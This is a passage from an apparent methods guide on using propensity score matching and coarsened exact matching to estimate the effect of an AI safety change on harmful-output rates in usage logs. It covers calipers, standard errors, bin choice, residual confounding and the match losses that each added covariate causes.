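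The comparison works only over many pairs. Among the conversations that score 0.8, half of the treated ones and half of the control ones are about cybersecurity, and the rest are about distress. If the analyst pairs them at random, about a quarter of the pairs will match a treated cybersecurity prompt with a control distress prompt, and another quarter will do the reverse. Suppose that without the change, 12% of the cybersecurity prompts and 4% of the distress prompts would have produced harm. The first kind of mismatch then pushes the estimate up and the second pushes it down by the same amount, and without the change both groups would have an expected harm rate of 8%.

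This cancels more fully when there are more pairs. With 50 pairs, the share of cybersecurity prompts will typically differ between the two groups by about 10 percentage points, which moves the harm rate by 0.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, the typical difference is one point, which moves the harm rate by 0.08 points. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* (Wan, 2026) compares these differences to the chance imbalances in a randomised trial, which make an estimate noisier but do not bias it. The differences grow as the analyst discards pairs, and a well-known criticism of propensity score matching starts from this fact.

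Propensity score matching is especially useful for rare traits. Rosenbaum and Rubin point out that it can balance such a trait across the groups without matching it within each pair. For example, a past suspension might appear on one account in a thousand, and matching it exactly may lead to worse matches on everything else.

### Fitting the score

In most logs the analyst has to estimate the score. The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the logit of the score, the logarithm of the odds of treatment, as a weighted sum of the covariates:

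log[e(X) / (1 − e(X))] = α₀ + α₁X₁ + … + αₖXₖ

The analyst can add squares and products of covariates where a straight line is too simple. Alternatively, boosted trees add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it, and capture curves and interactions that the analyst didn't specify. A model this flexible can also memorise which conversations got the change, so the analyst can score each conversation with a model fitted to the others.

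Estimating the propensity score does not use the outcome. The goal is not to predict treatment as accurately as possible, because a near-perfect prediction would leave almost nobody to match.

Matching on an estimated propensity score works about as well as matching on the true score when the form of the model is right. Rosenbaum and Rubin report a simulation with 50 treated units and 200 controls, in which the two groups initially differed by one standard deviation. Matching on the estimated score removed 90% of the bias, and matching on the true score removed 89%. The number of controls mattered much more. With only 100, the estimated score removed 67% and the true score 69%, because many treated units had no close match left.

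### Forming the pairs

Analysts usually match on the logit of the propensity score rather than on the score. Scores of 0.01 and 0.02 differ by only 0.01, but a conversation with the higher score was twice as likely to get the safety change. The logits of these two scores are 0.70 apart, while the logits of 0.50 and 0.51 are only 0.04 apart. This matters when a safety change reaches a small share of traffic, because most scores will then be near zero.

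The nearest control conversation may still be a poor match, so the analyst sets a maximum distance, called the caliper. The main support for the standard choice, 0.2 standard deviations of the logit, comes from simulations in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* (Austin, 2010). If the standard deviation is 1.5, the caliper is 0.3. A treated conversation with a score of 0.80 can then match a control scoring between about 0.75 and 0.84, and one with a score of 0.02 can match a control scoring between about 0.015 and 0.027.

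A narrow caliper reduces bias because the pairs are closer, but it leaves fewer pairs, which makes the estimate noisier. Austin simulated data sets of 10,000 people, a quarter of them treated, with ten covariates, and tried 50 calipers on each. When at least some covariates were continuous, a caliper at or near 0.2 gave the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and noise. It removed at least 98% of the bias. When every covariate had only two values, the caliper's width hardly mattered.

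About 29% of Austin's simulated people would have had the outcome without treatment, whereas harmful outputs may occur in 0.1% of conversations or fewer. The best caliper for a usage log could therefore be wider or narrower than the best one in Austin's simulations. With millions of conversations, a narrow caliper can still leave enough matches, but if the log has only 40 harmful outputs, losing five of them could noticeably weaken the estimate. It is sensible to try several widths and count the treated conversations each one loses before looking at the outcomes.

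**With or without replacement.** According to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, the most common form is one-to-one matching within a caliper and without replacement, so each control can be matched only once. This is a bad default for a safety change that covers most of the risky traffic. The example has 8,000 treated high-risk conversations but only 2,000 high-risk controls, so 6,000 treated conversations go unmatched. The remaining 4,000 pairs are half high-risk and half low-risk, and they give an estimated fall of 2.25 percentage points, whereas the effect on the treated is a fall of 3.3 points.

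Dropping the caliper would be worse. Matching would then pair each of the 10,000 treated conversations with a different one of the 10,000 controls, so the result would be the same as the raw comparison, with its apparent rise of 0.9 points.

Matching with replacement allows the same control to be used several times. In the example, each high-risk control is matched to four treated conversations on average, all 10,000 treated conversations have a match, and the expected estimate is the correct 3.3 points. However, much of the weight in the estimate now falls on a few controls.

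**One match or several.** When controls far outnumber treated conversations, the analyst can give each treated conversation several matches and average their outcomes. Abadie and Imbens (2016), in *Matching on the Estimated Propensity Score*, note that analysts often use just one match, which keeps the matches close, while using more reduces the variance. The gain is limited because extra controls don't reduce the noise in the treated group. If harm is about equally common in both groups, going from one match to four cuts the standard error by about a fifth, and no number of matches would cut it by as much as a third.

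**Greedy or optimal.** A greedy algorithm goes through the treated conversations one at a time and matches each to the closest unused control. Suppose two treated conversations have logits of 1.0 and 1.3, two controls have logits of 0.75 and 1.2, and the caliper is 0.3. If the algorithm starts with the treated conversation at 1.0, it takes the control at 1.2, and the other treated conversation has no control left within the caliper. If it starts with the one at 1.3, both treated conversations get a match. Optimal matching avoids this problem by choosing all the pairs together to minimize the total distance, but it takes more computation on a large log. The order makes no difference in matching with replacement, because controls can be reused.

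### Estimating the effect

The simplest estimate is the harm rate of the treated conversations minus the rate of their matches. For each treated conversation i, the analyst subtracts the average outcome of its matches from its own outcome, and then averages over the n matched treated conversations:

estimated effect = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Yᵢ − average Y of i's matches)

The analyst can also fit a regression to the matched data, with the treatment and the covariates as predictors of harm. Wan proves that a linear regression on the matched data gives the right answer in large samples if the score is correct, the pairs match on it exactly, and the effect is the same for everyone. This holds even if the regression leaves out covariates or assumes the wrong shape for their influence. Under these ideal conditions the regression step is optional, because the plain difference in rates is the same as a regression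 with every covariate left out.

Real pairs match only to within a caliper, so regression is still worthwhile. It can remove some of the small remaining differences, and it usually makes the estimate more precise. With very few harmful outputs, however, a regression with dozens of covariates will be unstable, so it is safer to include only a handful of important ones. *Optimizing matching and analysis combinations for estimating causal effects* recommends full matching, which sorts the data into sets containing at least one treated and one control unit each, followed by a doubly robust analysis, which combines a model of treatment with a model of the outcome and needs only one of them to be right. This combination did well across many simulated scenarios, but the best method varies, so the paper also advises running a simulation that resembles the actual study.

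Regression can also repair an estimate when the caliper has dropped some of the treated conversations. Wan lets the effect vary with a covariate in the matched data, and then averages it over the covariate's values among all the original treated units. In the example, matching without replacement finds a fall of 4.0 points for high-risk prompts and 0.5 for low-risk ones. Weighting these by the original treated mix, which is four fifths high-risk, gives

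0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.3 points

This works only if the unmatched high-risk conversations would have responded to the change like the matched ones.

### When the score model is wrong

Everything above assumed that the estimated score is close to the true one. Suppose the analyst fits a logistic regression with topic and length as separate terms. In the table, half of the cybersecurity prompts got the safety change, as did half of the distress prompts, half of the long prompts and half of the short ones. Neither topic nor length predicts the change on its own, so the regression gives every conversation a score of 0.5.

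Matching on that score means pairing conversations at random. The expected result is again an apparent rise of 0.9 points, although the change cut harm by 3.3 points. More data will not correct this, because the treated group really does contain more of the dangerous combinations. Comparing the groups one covariate at a time would not reveal the problem, because they have identical shares of each topic and each length. The influence of length depends on the topic, and the regression omits this interaction. Adding the product of topic and length to the regression changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.2.

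Abadie and Imbens note that a misspecified model typically makes the estimate inconsistent, so that it converges to the wrong value as the data grow, unless the score still balances the covariates. In the example, a model that gave scores of 0.7 and 0.3 would be wrong about every conversation, but it would separate the high-risk prompts from the low-risk ones and lead to the same matches. Analysts therefore commonly fit a score, check the balance it produces, and revise the model if the balance is poor.

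Misspecification also helps explain why published simulations disagree about propensity matching. Iacus and colleagues found that coarsened exact matching did much better, while Wan mostly finds the opposite. As Wan points out, Iacus and colleagues estimated the score with a misspecified model, whereas Wan's simulations use a correctly specified one. The results are compatible because only Wan's show how propensity matching performs when the score balances the covariates. Wan accepts that a wrong model can leave propensity matching more biased than coarsened exact matching, and suggests boosted regression as a safeguard.

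How the change reached users determines which of these cases a usage log resembles more. If a router applied the safety change with probabilities that the developer set, the developer can look up the true scores. A developer who knows only the router's inputs can at least include them in the model. If the router is a neural network, logistic regression with a few simple terms approximates it poorly, so boosted trees are a better starting point. If users switched the setting on themselves, nobody knows the right model, and Wan's assumption of a correct one is hard to defend.

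### Standard errors

For one-to-one matching without replacement, the analyst can calculate the standard error from the pairs in which only one output was harmful. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the treated output was harmful, and c the number in which only the control output was. The estimated effect is (b − c)/n, and its variance is

[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n²

The 4,000 pairs in the example would have about b = 84 and c = 174, giving an effect of −2.25 points with a standard error of 0.40. Austin recommends such paired calculations, but they change little when harm is rare. Ignoring the pairing here would also give a standard error of 0.40, since very few pairs have two harmful outputs.

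The paired bootstrap is an alternative that also works when the estimate comes from a regression. The analyst draws n whole pairs at random from the matched sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect. After repeating this a thousand or so times, the analyst uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. Geldof, Popovic and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbour Propensity Score Matching and Bootstrapping for Estimating Binary Patient Response*, remark that researchers rarely combine bootstrapping with propensity matching. Both this method and the formula treat the pairs as independent, which is wrong if the same user appears in several. A simple remedy is to sample one conversation per user before matching.

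Matching with replacement needs a different standard error formula because the same control can enter the estimate repeatedly. Treating the 10,000 matches in the example as 10,000 separate control conversations would give a standard error of about 0.3 points. The true figure is more than 0.5 points, because one fifth of the controls account for most of the matches.

The ordinary bootstrap, which redraws individual conversations and then matches them again, does not solve this. Abadie and Imbens proved in earlier work that it is not valid in general for matching estimators. The precision of the estimate depends on how often each control is used as a match, and redrawing the data distorts those counts. Some treated conversations appear two or three times in a redrawn sample, and all copies of the same conversation are matched to the same nearest control, while about 37% of the original controls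 are missing. A larger log does not remove the distortion. But when all the covariates are discrete, as in the example, the analyst can compare each treated conversation with every control that has the same score, and standard bootstrap methods then work.

The propensity score is itself an estimate, which affects the precision of the result. Abadie and Imbens derived the large-sample correction for this, and its direction depends on which effect the analyst is estimating. For the average effect over everyone, matching on the estimated score is never less precise than matching on the true one, because the estimated score also reflects chance imbalances in the sample, and matching on it removes some of them. An analyst who ignores the correction for this effect will report intervals that are, if anything, too wide.

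For the effect on the treated, the correction has two parts:

corrected variance = variance with the true score − gain from estimating the score + uncertainty about whom the effect is averaged over

The last part arises because the score determines which kinds of conversation count as treated, and how often. It disappears if the effect is the same for everyone, but safety changes rarely have such a uniform effect. In the example, the fall is eight times as large for high-risk prompts as for low-risk ones. Intervals that ignore that the score was estimated can therefore be too wide or too narrow, and the analyst should use software that applies the correction specific to the effect on the treated.

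### Different results from the same data

Greedy matching usually takes the treated units in random order, so rerunning it on the same data can produce different pairs and a different estimate. In *Greedy caliper propensity score matching can yield variable estimates*, Komen, Belitser and colleagues (2021) measured how much the estimates vary by simulating 36 groups of patients and matching each group 1,000 times, changing only the random order. They tested two versions of the algorithm, one that picked any control within the caliper and one that picked the nearest.

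The variation was largest in a group of 500 patients, of whom about 20% received the treatment and 10% had the outcome. The true odds ratio was 1.5, where 1 means no effect. When the algorithm picked any control within the caliper, the estimates ranged from 0.53 to 10.00, with the middle half between 1.11 and 1.67. With 10,000 patients, the range narrowed to 1.21 to 1.95, or to 1.46 to 1.57 if the algorithm picked the nearest control. Real data on blood thinners and strokes in Stockholm showed the same pattern. Among 1,594 patients, the estimated hazard ratio ranged from 0.52, about half the risk, to 2.43, more than double the risk.

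Usage logs are much larger than this, but a matched sample from them can still contain very few harmful outputs. The matched samples from the 500 patients contained fewer than 20 people with the outcome. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a matched sample of 18,000 conversations contains about 18 harmful outputs, and moving a few of them in or out would change the result just as much.

The confidence intervals are still useful despite this finding. The estimate of 10.00 had an interval from 1.28 to 78.1, which is wide enough to show that the estimate is worth very little. In the 12 simulated groups where the treatment had no effect, no more than 0.5% of the repeated matchings gave a statistically significant result. A stable estimate can also be wrong. Picking the nearest control in the group of 500 kept every estimate between 0.90 and 1.00, well below the true 1.5. Each of those matchings left at least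 one covariate out of balance, and Komen and colleagues note that picking the nearest control might introduce some bias.

The greater danger is that someone could choose the order that gives the answer they prefer. In one group of 2,500 with a true odds ratio of 1.5, about 38% of the matchings gave a significant result, so an analyst could have reported either a significant or a non-significant one. Repeating the matching until every covariate looks balanced does not solve this, since Komen and colleagues found that keeping only the well-balanced matchings reduced the variation only slightly. They advise against random ordering and suggest optimal matching, or greedy matching that starts with the closest pairs. A developer who uses a random order should fix it before looking at any outcomes, and report how much the estimate varies across a few hundred other orders.

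## How to do coarsened exact matching

In coarsened exact matching, the analyst divides each covariate into bins and compares only conversations that fall in the same bin on every covariate. The method uses no propensity score and no random matching order, so two analysts who apply the same bins to the same log get the same matched sample. The results depend mostly on how the analyst chooses the bins.

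### Choosing the bins

Iacus and colleagues recommend setting the bins by hand, based on what each covariate measures. Two values belong in the same bin if the difference between them hardly matters. Years of education, for example, divide naturally at high school and college graduation. A college dropout and a first-year graduate student would then fall in different bins, even though a rule that allowed a difference of up to five years would match them.

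In a usage log, the analyst might group users by whether they have zero, one, or at least two past flags, assuming that the first flag is more informative than the tenth. The analyst can match on language without binning it, but can also merge rare languages. Missing values can form their own category, which suits accounts too new to have a history.

The best basis for choosing bin boundaries is knowledge of how the safety change was assigned to requests. Suppose a router applied it at random to 20% of requests with a risk score below 0.5 and to 80% of those above. If the bins break at 0.5, every request in a bin had the same chance of getting the change, so treated and control requests in that bin differ only by chance. A bin from 0.4 to 0.6 would mix requests from both sides of the threshold, and most of its treated requests would come from the riskier half.

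When nobody knows enough to set the bins, software can do it. MatchIt's *Coarsened Exact Matching*, the manual page for a package in the statistical language R, gives Sturges' rule as the default for numeric covariates:

number of bins = log₂(n) + 1, rounded up

where n is the number of observations. A sample of 300 gets 10 bins per covariate, and a million conversations get 21.

MatchIt makes these bins equally wide, which works badly for the skewed covariates common in usage logs. If users' past messages range from 0 to 2,000, each of the 21 bins is about 95 messages wide. A newcomer then shares a bin with someone who has sent 90 messages, while many of the upper bins are almost empty. Bins that each hold the same number of conversations handle skew better, but a covariate with many zeros usually needs a separate bin for them. In data from a US job-training program, a standard test case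 for matching methods, Iacus and colleagues gave people with no earnings their own bin and divided the rest into four bins at the quartiles.

The manual advises changing the bins until the balance and the remaining sample size are acceptable. This is legitimate if the analyst hasn't looked at the outcomes, but it leaves a lot of room for choice. In an April preprint, *Post-matching analysis after coarsened exact matching*, Wan (2026) complains that applied studies rarely justify their bins and recommends reporting the results under several sets of bins. A developer could write down one main set in advance, along with a finer and a coarser alternative.

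### Forming strata and weighting the controls

Each combination of bins is a stratum. The computer labels every conversation with its bin numbers, such as "2-1-4", and counts the treated and control conversations that share each label. It doesn't have to list the empty combinations, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of conversations. *Generalized coarsened confounding for causal effects* (2025) lists suitability for large database queries among the method's main advantages. A developer can run the matching as an ordinary query where it stores the logs.

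The analyst then drops every stratum that lacks either treated or control conversations. In the remaining strata, each treated conversation gets a weight of 1, and each control conversation in stratum s gets the weight

wₛ = (M₀ / M₁) × (m₁ₛ / m₀ₛ)

Here m₁ₛ and m₀ₛ are the numbers of treated and control conversations in stratum s, and M₁ and M₀ are the totals over all kept strata. The fraction m₁ₛ/m₀ₛ gives the controls the same mix of strata as the treated conversations. The fraction M₀/M₁ only rescales the weights so they add up to the number of matched controls.

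The constructed example has two strata and 10,000 conversations in each group, so the first fraction is 1:

low-risk: 1 × (2,000 / 8,000) = 0.25

high-risk: 1 × (8,000 / 2,000) = 4

These are the weights that the original reweighting used, so the control rate is again 6.6% and the estimated fall 3.3 percentage points.

MatchIt computes these weights in a different way. It uses the share of treated conversations in each stratum, here 0.2 and 0.8, as the propensity score and weights the controls by the odds, 0.2/0.8 and 0.8/0.2. Coarsened exact matching therefore does estimate the propensity score, but with a separate value for each stratum rather than one formula for all of them.

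The software can also pair conversations one to one within strata, which removes the need for weights. In the example, pairing would discard 6,000 high-risk treated conversations and give an estimate of 2.25 points, as one-to-one propensity matching without replacement did. Weighting is better when strata with many treated conversations have few controls.

After matching, the analyst discards the bins and returns to the covariates' original values. The simplest estimate is the difference in weighted harm rates between the treated and control groups. A weighted regression of harm on treatment gives the same number, and adding the original covariates to the regression adjusts for differences that remain within the bins.

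Standard errors have to reflect the weights. The usual formula for the effective number of controls is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

10,000² / (8,000 × 0.25² + 2,000 × 4²) ≈ 3,100

so the 10,000 weighted controls are worth only about 3,100 equally weighted ones. Iacus, King and Porro (2019), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Matching Methods in Causal Research*, object that existing theories of inference for matching require exact matches, which most applications lack. They propose a theory under which analysts can treat matching as preparation of the data and then use familiar methods for calculating uncertainty. On a usage log, those methods must still allow for users who appear more than once.

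### What the analyst fixes in advance

In coarsened exact matching, the analyst decides how much imbalance to tolerate and then finds out how many conversations are left. When matching each treated conversation to its nearest propensity score, the analyst largely sets the number of matches first and checks the balance afterward.

Iacus, King and Porro (2011), in *Multivariate Matching Methods That Are Monotonic Imbalance Bounding*, prove that the weighted means of a covariate in the two matched groups cannot differ by more than the width of its widest bin. The proof is short. The weights give each stratum the same share of both groups, so the difference in means is an average of the differences within strata:

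X̄₁ − X̄₀ = Σₛ (m₁ₛ / M₁) × (X̄₁ₛ − X̄₀ₛ)

All the values in a stratum lie in the same bin, so the matched groups' averages within a stratum can't differ by more than the bin's width, and neither can the average of these differences across strata. If the analyst sorts account age into 30-day bins, the average account ages of the matched groups will differ by at most 30 days. This limit holds without assumptions about how the data arose.

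The bound for each covariate depends only on that covariate's own bins, so narrowing the bins for risk doesn't change the 30-day limit on account age. Propensity score matching doesn't separate the covariates this way, as Iacus and colleagues show by comparing 297 people in the job-training program with 2,490 people from a survey. When they added squared earnings to the score model to improve the balance on 1974 earnings, the gap between the groups grew from $3,707 to $3,809. Using finer earnings bins in coarsened exact matching instead shrank the gap from $1,159 to $1,047. The gap in education rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.13 years. This was possible because the bound limits only the largest possible imbalance.

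Coarsened exact matching also does not require the analyst to model who gets treated. In the earlier example with topic and length, propensity matching gave a wrong estimate because the logistic regression omitted their interaction. Coarsened exact matching on topic and length forms four strata and gives the correct estimate, a fall of 3.3 points, even if the analyst never suspects an interaction.

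Iacus and colleagues also claim that coarsened exact matching gives some protection against errors in the covariates, which matters for logs because a classifier often supplies the topic or risk label. They added random errors, averaging $1,000, to earnings in the job-training data and matched again. Coarsened exact matching kept 95% of the treated people and 98% of the controls in the matched sample, while propensity matching kept about 70% of the controls. A stable sample can still be biased, because a dangerous prompt that the classifier rates as harmless will be in the wrong stratum every time the analyst repeats the matching.

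### Confounding inside a bin

The label "high-risk" in the constructed example is a coarse bin. Suppose the risk classifier also recorded a finer score that separates high-risk from very high-risk prompts.

| Prompts | Treated | Harm rate | Control | Harm rate | Control weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 2,000 | 0.5% | 8,000 | 1.0% | 0.25 |
| High-risk | 2,000 | 2.0% | 1,500 | 6.0% | 1.33 |
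| Very high-risk | 6,000 | 4.67% | 500 | 14.0% | 12 |

The last two rows add up to the old high-risk row, with the same conversations and the same harmful outputs. But the reweighted control rate is now

0.2 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% + 0.6 × 14% = 9.8%

and the estimated fall is 9.8 − 3.3 = 6.5 points instead of 3.3. The coarse bin hid half the effect.

It did so because three quarters of the treated conversations in the old bin were very high-risk, compared with one quarter of the controls. Wan defines this within-bin gap as

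δ = E[X | T = 1, C = c] − E[X | T = 0, C = c]

where X is the original covariate and C = c means that the conversation falls in bin c. If X is 1 for very high-risk prompts and 0 for the others, the gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Without the safety change, very high-risk prompts produce harm 8 points more often than high-risk ones. The control rate for the bin is therefore 0.5 × 8 = 4 points too low, at 8% instead of 12%. Since four fifths of the treated conversations are in this bin, the whole estimate is off by 3.2 points.

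A larger log would not remove the gap. As the sample grows, the observed gap converges to δ, which is zero only in special cases, such as when treatment is unrelated to the original covariate within the bin. If the change had reached conversations in the bin at random, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 percentage points, and ten times as much data would cut that to 0.4. The actual gap is 50 points and would stay at about 50 in the larger log. The standard error would shrink to about a third of its size, but the estimate would still be wrong.

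This is residual confounding, since the finer score was already in the log. Iacus and colleagues show that narrower bins also limit the error in the estimated effect, as long as the outcome without treatment does not change too abruptly with the covariates. That guarantee still holds here. The outcome without treatment varies by 8 points across the high-risk bin, so the error can be at most 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points, and the actual error is 3.2. But the limit is nearly twice the estimate of 3.3 points, so it is too wide to tell us much about the true effect.

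Wan considers the method circular, because the analyst discards information to make matching possible and must then assume that this information didn't matter. This criticism is too harsh when the bins follow the assignment rule, as in the router example, but it describes the usual case well. Propensity score matching has no advantage if the analyst gives it only the coarse label, but it can avoid the problem by using the finer risk score. The three kinds of prompt would then have propensity scores of 0.20, 0.57 and 0.92.

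Splitting the bin makes the estimate less precise. The 500 very high-risk controls are 5% of the control group but now receive 60% of its weight, which raises the standard error from half a percentage point to almost one point. The split is clearly worthwhile here because it removes a much larger bias, but it might not be with only 20 very high-risk controls.

### Regression on the original values

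An analyst who has to keep wide bins can try to remove the remaining confounding by regression. Iacus and colleagues recommend this whenever the matched groups are only approximately balanced, but many applied studies skip it. According to Wan, clinical researchers often describe coarsened exact matching as if it created a randomised experiment within each stratum, and then analyse the matched data with simple paired tests.

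In the example, the analyst could keep the two original strata, with weights of 0.25 and 4, and fit a weighted linear regression that includes all three risk levels. With a single treatment effect, the regression estimates a fall of 5.1 points. This is better than 3.3 but short of 6.5, because the model assumes that the change cut harm by the same number of points at every risk level. If the effect can instead differ by risk level, averaging it over the treated conversations gives 6.5.

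Wan tested how much the choice of regression matters in simulated data sets of 10,000 people, with about 30% treated and 40% having the outcome. The data had one binary confounder and one continuous confounder with a strongly curved relationship to both treatment and outcome. Wan divided the continuous confounder into 5 to 50 bins of equal width, paired treated and control people at random within strata, and estimated the odds ratio, which was truly 1.5, in three ways. The table gives averages over 5,000 repetitions.

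| Bins | No adjustment | Straight-line adjustment | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.397 | 0.848 | 1.510 |
| 10 | 0.985 | 1.180 | 1.510 |
| 20 | 1.340 | 1.440 | 1.500 |
| 30 | 1.440 | 1.480 | 1.500 |
| 50 | 1.480 | 1.490 | 1.500 |

With five bins and no adjustment, a treatment that raises the odds of the outcome by 50% appears to cut them by 60%. A regression on the original covariates with the correct curve and interaction gives almost exactly the right estimate at every level of coarsening. The middle column is probably closest to practice, since analysts often add covariates as linear terms. Its estimates are good with 20 bins or more and poor with 10 or fewer.

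Like five bins, the default setting would not have been safe. It uses Sturges' rule, which gives 15 bins for 10,000 observations. That falls between the rows for 10 and 20 bins, so the unadjusted odds ratio would presumably be between 0.985 and 1.34.

The results also support part of the original case for the method. Iacus and colleagues argue that finer bins limit how much the estimate can depend on the choice of regression, and in Wan's simulation the estimates in the three columns converge as the number of bins grows. Both sides agree that analysts should adjust for the original covariates after matching, but they disagree about how much matching achieves before that adjustment. Wan thinks it mainly shifts the need for modelling from the treatment to the outcome.

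That shift is a problem when harms are rare, because the log contains much less information about harm than about treatment. A log of a million conversations may contain hundreds of thousands of treated ones, enough to estimate a complicated model of who got the change, but only a few hundred harmful outputs, too few to reveal curves and interactions in a model of harm. Wan's simulated outcome affected 40% of people, so the correct model was much easier to estimate than it would be on most safety data, even if the analyst knew its form. A developer studying rare harms should therefore put more effort into narrow bins for the few covariates that matter most, and rely less on regression to adjust for differences within wide bins.

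### Treated conversations without a match

Narrow bins leave some treated conversations in strata with no controls. If the analyst drops these conversations, the estimate describes the effect only on the treated conversations that were matched. Iacus and colleagues call this a local effect. A caliper in propensity score matching restricts the estimate in the same way.

The difference can be large. Suppose the router had sent every very high-risk prompt to the safer model, so that the 500 very high-risk controls in the table did not exist. The analyst would drop the 6,000 very high-risk treated conversations and keep 4,000, half low-risk and half high-risk. Their harm rate is 1.25%, the reweighted control rate is 3.5%, and the estimated fall is 2.25 percentage points. That estimate is correct for these 4,000 conversations, where the change prevented about 90 harmful outputs, but the change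 prevented about 650 across all 10,000 treated conversations.

Iacus and colleagues see three options when matches are missing. The analyst can give up, use a model to guess the missing outcomes, or narrow the question to the conversations that have matches. They consider the last option reasonable if the analyst is open about it, and they suggest combining it with the second:

overall effect = (local effect × M₁ + modelled effect × (N₁ − M₁)) / N₁

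where N₁ is the number of treated conversations before matching. Reporting all three effects shows how much of the overall answer comes from data and how much from a model. In the example, the analyst might assume that very high-risk prompts had the same 4-point fall as high-risk ones, which gives an overall fall of 3.3 points. (That this equals the coarse-bin estimate is a coincidence.) Assuming instead that harm fell by the same proportion, two thirds, gives 6.5. Without controls, nothing in the log can settle which assumption is right.

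The job-training data are a real example of the same difficulty. Coarsened exact matching found controls for 176 of the 297 trainees, and the estimated effect for them was a loss of $1,224 in annual earnings. To get an effect for all 297, Iacus and colleagues filled in effects for the other 121 in three ways, which gave overall losses of $555, $1,323 and $3,778. They take this as an argument for reporting the local effect, which depends much less on the method. But a stable estimate can still be inaccurate, and they note that earlier work had found it impossible to recover the program's true effect on all the trainees from this comparison group.

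They also argue that the population in most studies is already somewhat arbitrary. Even a randomised medical trial usually enrols whichever patients come to the hospital and agree to take part. This argument is less persuasive for a developer, which has a record of nearly all its traffic and wants to know how the change affected it. Unmatched conversations are also unlikely to be a random selection. Safety changes apply mainly to risky prompts, so matching controls tend to be scarce where the risk is highest and the change matters most.

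Readers may mistake a local effect for the effect in the whole sample. MatchIt's guide warns that discarding units makes it less clear which effect the analyst is estimating, and even careful authors can blur the distinction. Iacus and colleagues reanalysed a 2008 study by the economist Ebonya Washington on whether having daughters leads members of the US Congress to vote more liberally. They ran 656 versions of the regression. When they used all 430 members, the estimated effect of a daughter ranged from −3.03 to 6.11 points on a 100-point voting score. The range narrowed to between 3.04 and 4.80 for the 175 matched members, so the estimate depended much less on the choice of regression after matching.

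They then concluded that the effect "is even larger than her regression model indicated", since their main estimate was 3.2 points and Washington's was 2.2. But the two estimates are for different groups, as they acknowledge. The matched members with daughters were four years younger on average than all the members with daughters, and the share of Republicans among them was 24 percentage points higher. The effect may simply be larger for members like these.

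Iacus and colleagues want every matching study to describe who was left in the matched sample, and they note that few do. When the developer reports the estimate, the same sentence should give the share of treated conversations that were matched. The developer should also compare the matched and dropped conversations on risk, topic and language. It can count the harmful outputs in the dropped conversations too, because the log records them. In the example without very high-risk controls, the dropped conversations contained 280 of the treated group's 330 harmful outputs.

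## What each added covariate costs the two methods

A developer who suspects that a matched estimate is still confounded can usually find another covariate in the log, such as the device, the time of day or the number of messages the user sent that week. Each added covariate makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but it also makes treated conversations harder to match. Coarsened exact matching produces more empty strata with every added covariate, whether or not the two groups differ on it. Propensity score matching loses overlap only when the added covariate helps predict who got the safety change.

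### How fast the strata multiply

With b bins on each of p covariates, there are b^p strata. If N control conversations spread evenly over them, a treated conversation has at least one control in its stratum with probability

P(match) ≈ 1 − exp(−N / b^p)

The table applies this to 100,000 controls. Nineteen bins is what Sturges' rule, the software default, gives for a log of 200,000 conversations.

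| Bins per covariate | Covariates | Strata | Controls per stratum | Treated conversations with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 15 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 3 | 12 | 531,441 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 3 | 14 | 4,782,969 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 19 | 3 | 6,859 | 15 | nearly 100% |
| 19 | 4 | 130,321 | 0.77 | 54% |
| 19 | 5 | 2,476,099 | 0.04 | 4% |

The decline is sudden. With three bins per covariate, coarsened exact matching loses almost no matches at eight covariates and almost all of them at fourteen. A larger log only delays the decline. Ten times as many controls allow about two more covariates at the same match rate with three bins, and less than one more with nineteen.

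Matching works better on real logs than the formula predicts because conversations don't spread evenly across strata. Many covariates are correlated, as account age and the number of past messages surely are. If two covariates with three bins each agreed perfectly, they would fill only three of their nine strata. It also helps when most conversations share the same value of a covariate. Ten independent yes-or-no flags, each set on 5% of conversations, define 1,024 strata, but about 60% of conversations have no flags set and so fall in the same stratum.

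The unusual conversations are then the ones that lose their matches. In the same log, a treated conversation with four flags set would have, on average, fewer than 0.5 controls in its stratum. If the flags mark risky behavior, the method is worst at matching the conversations the developer cares about most.

### What lost matches do to a rare outcome

Suppose the analyst starts with 100,000 matched pairs, and the safety change halves harm from 0.10% to 0.05%. The controls should then produce about 100 harmful outputs and the treated conversations about 50. The difference divided by its standard error is

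z ≈ (100 − 50) / √(100 + 50) ≈ 4.1

which is far above the usual threshold of 1.96. If matching keeps only a fraction r of the pairs, both counts shrink by r and z shrinks by √r.

| Covariates (3 bins each) | Pairs kept | Harmful outputs, control | Harmful outputs, treated | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82,000 | 82 | 41 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 17,000 | 17 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 2,100 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

The analyst has about a 96% chance of detecting the fall with ten covariates and about a 39% chance with twelve. With fourteen there is essentially no chance, because only about three harmful outputs remain in total. Even if all three came from the controls, chance alone would put all three in the same group a quarter of the time.

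These are best cases because they assume that each matched treated conversation has its own control. In practice several may share one, which makes the estimate noisier. They also assume that the matched conversations are as risky as the unmatched ones. If the riskiest conversations are the hardest to match, the matched sample will lose harmful outputs faster than it loses pairs.

### Why coarser bins are not a free repair

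The analyst can recover the lost matches by using wider bins. Two bins on each of fourteen covariates make only 16,384 strata, with about six controls in each, and nearly every treated conversation has a match. But wider bins leave more confounding within each stratum.

Suppose the covariates are independent and normally distributed, the treated and control means differ modestly, and the risk of harm rises linearly with each covariate. Cutting every covariate into two equal-sized bins then removes about 64% of the confounding, while three bins remove 79% and five remove 90%. These shares are the same for one covariate or fourteen. If the 4.2 points of confounding in the constructed example had come from covariates like these, two bins would have left about 1.5 points, nearly half the size of the true effect.

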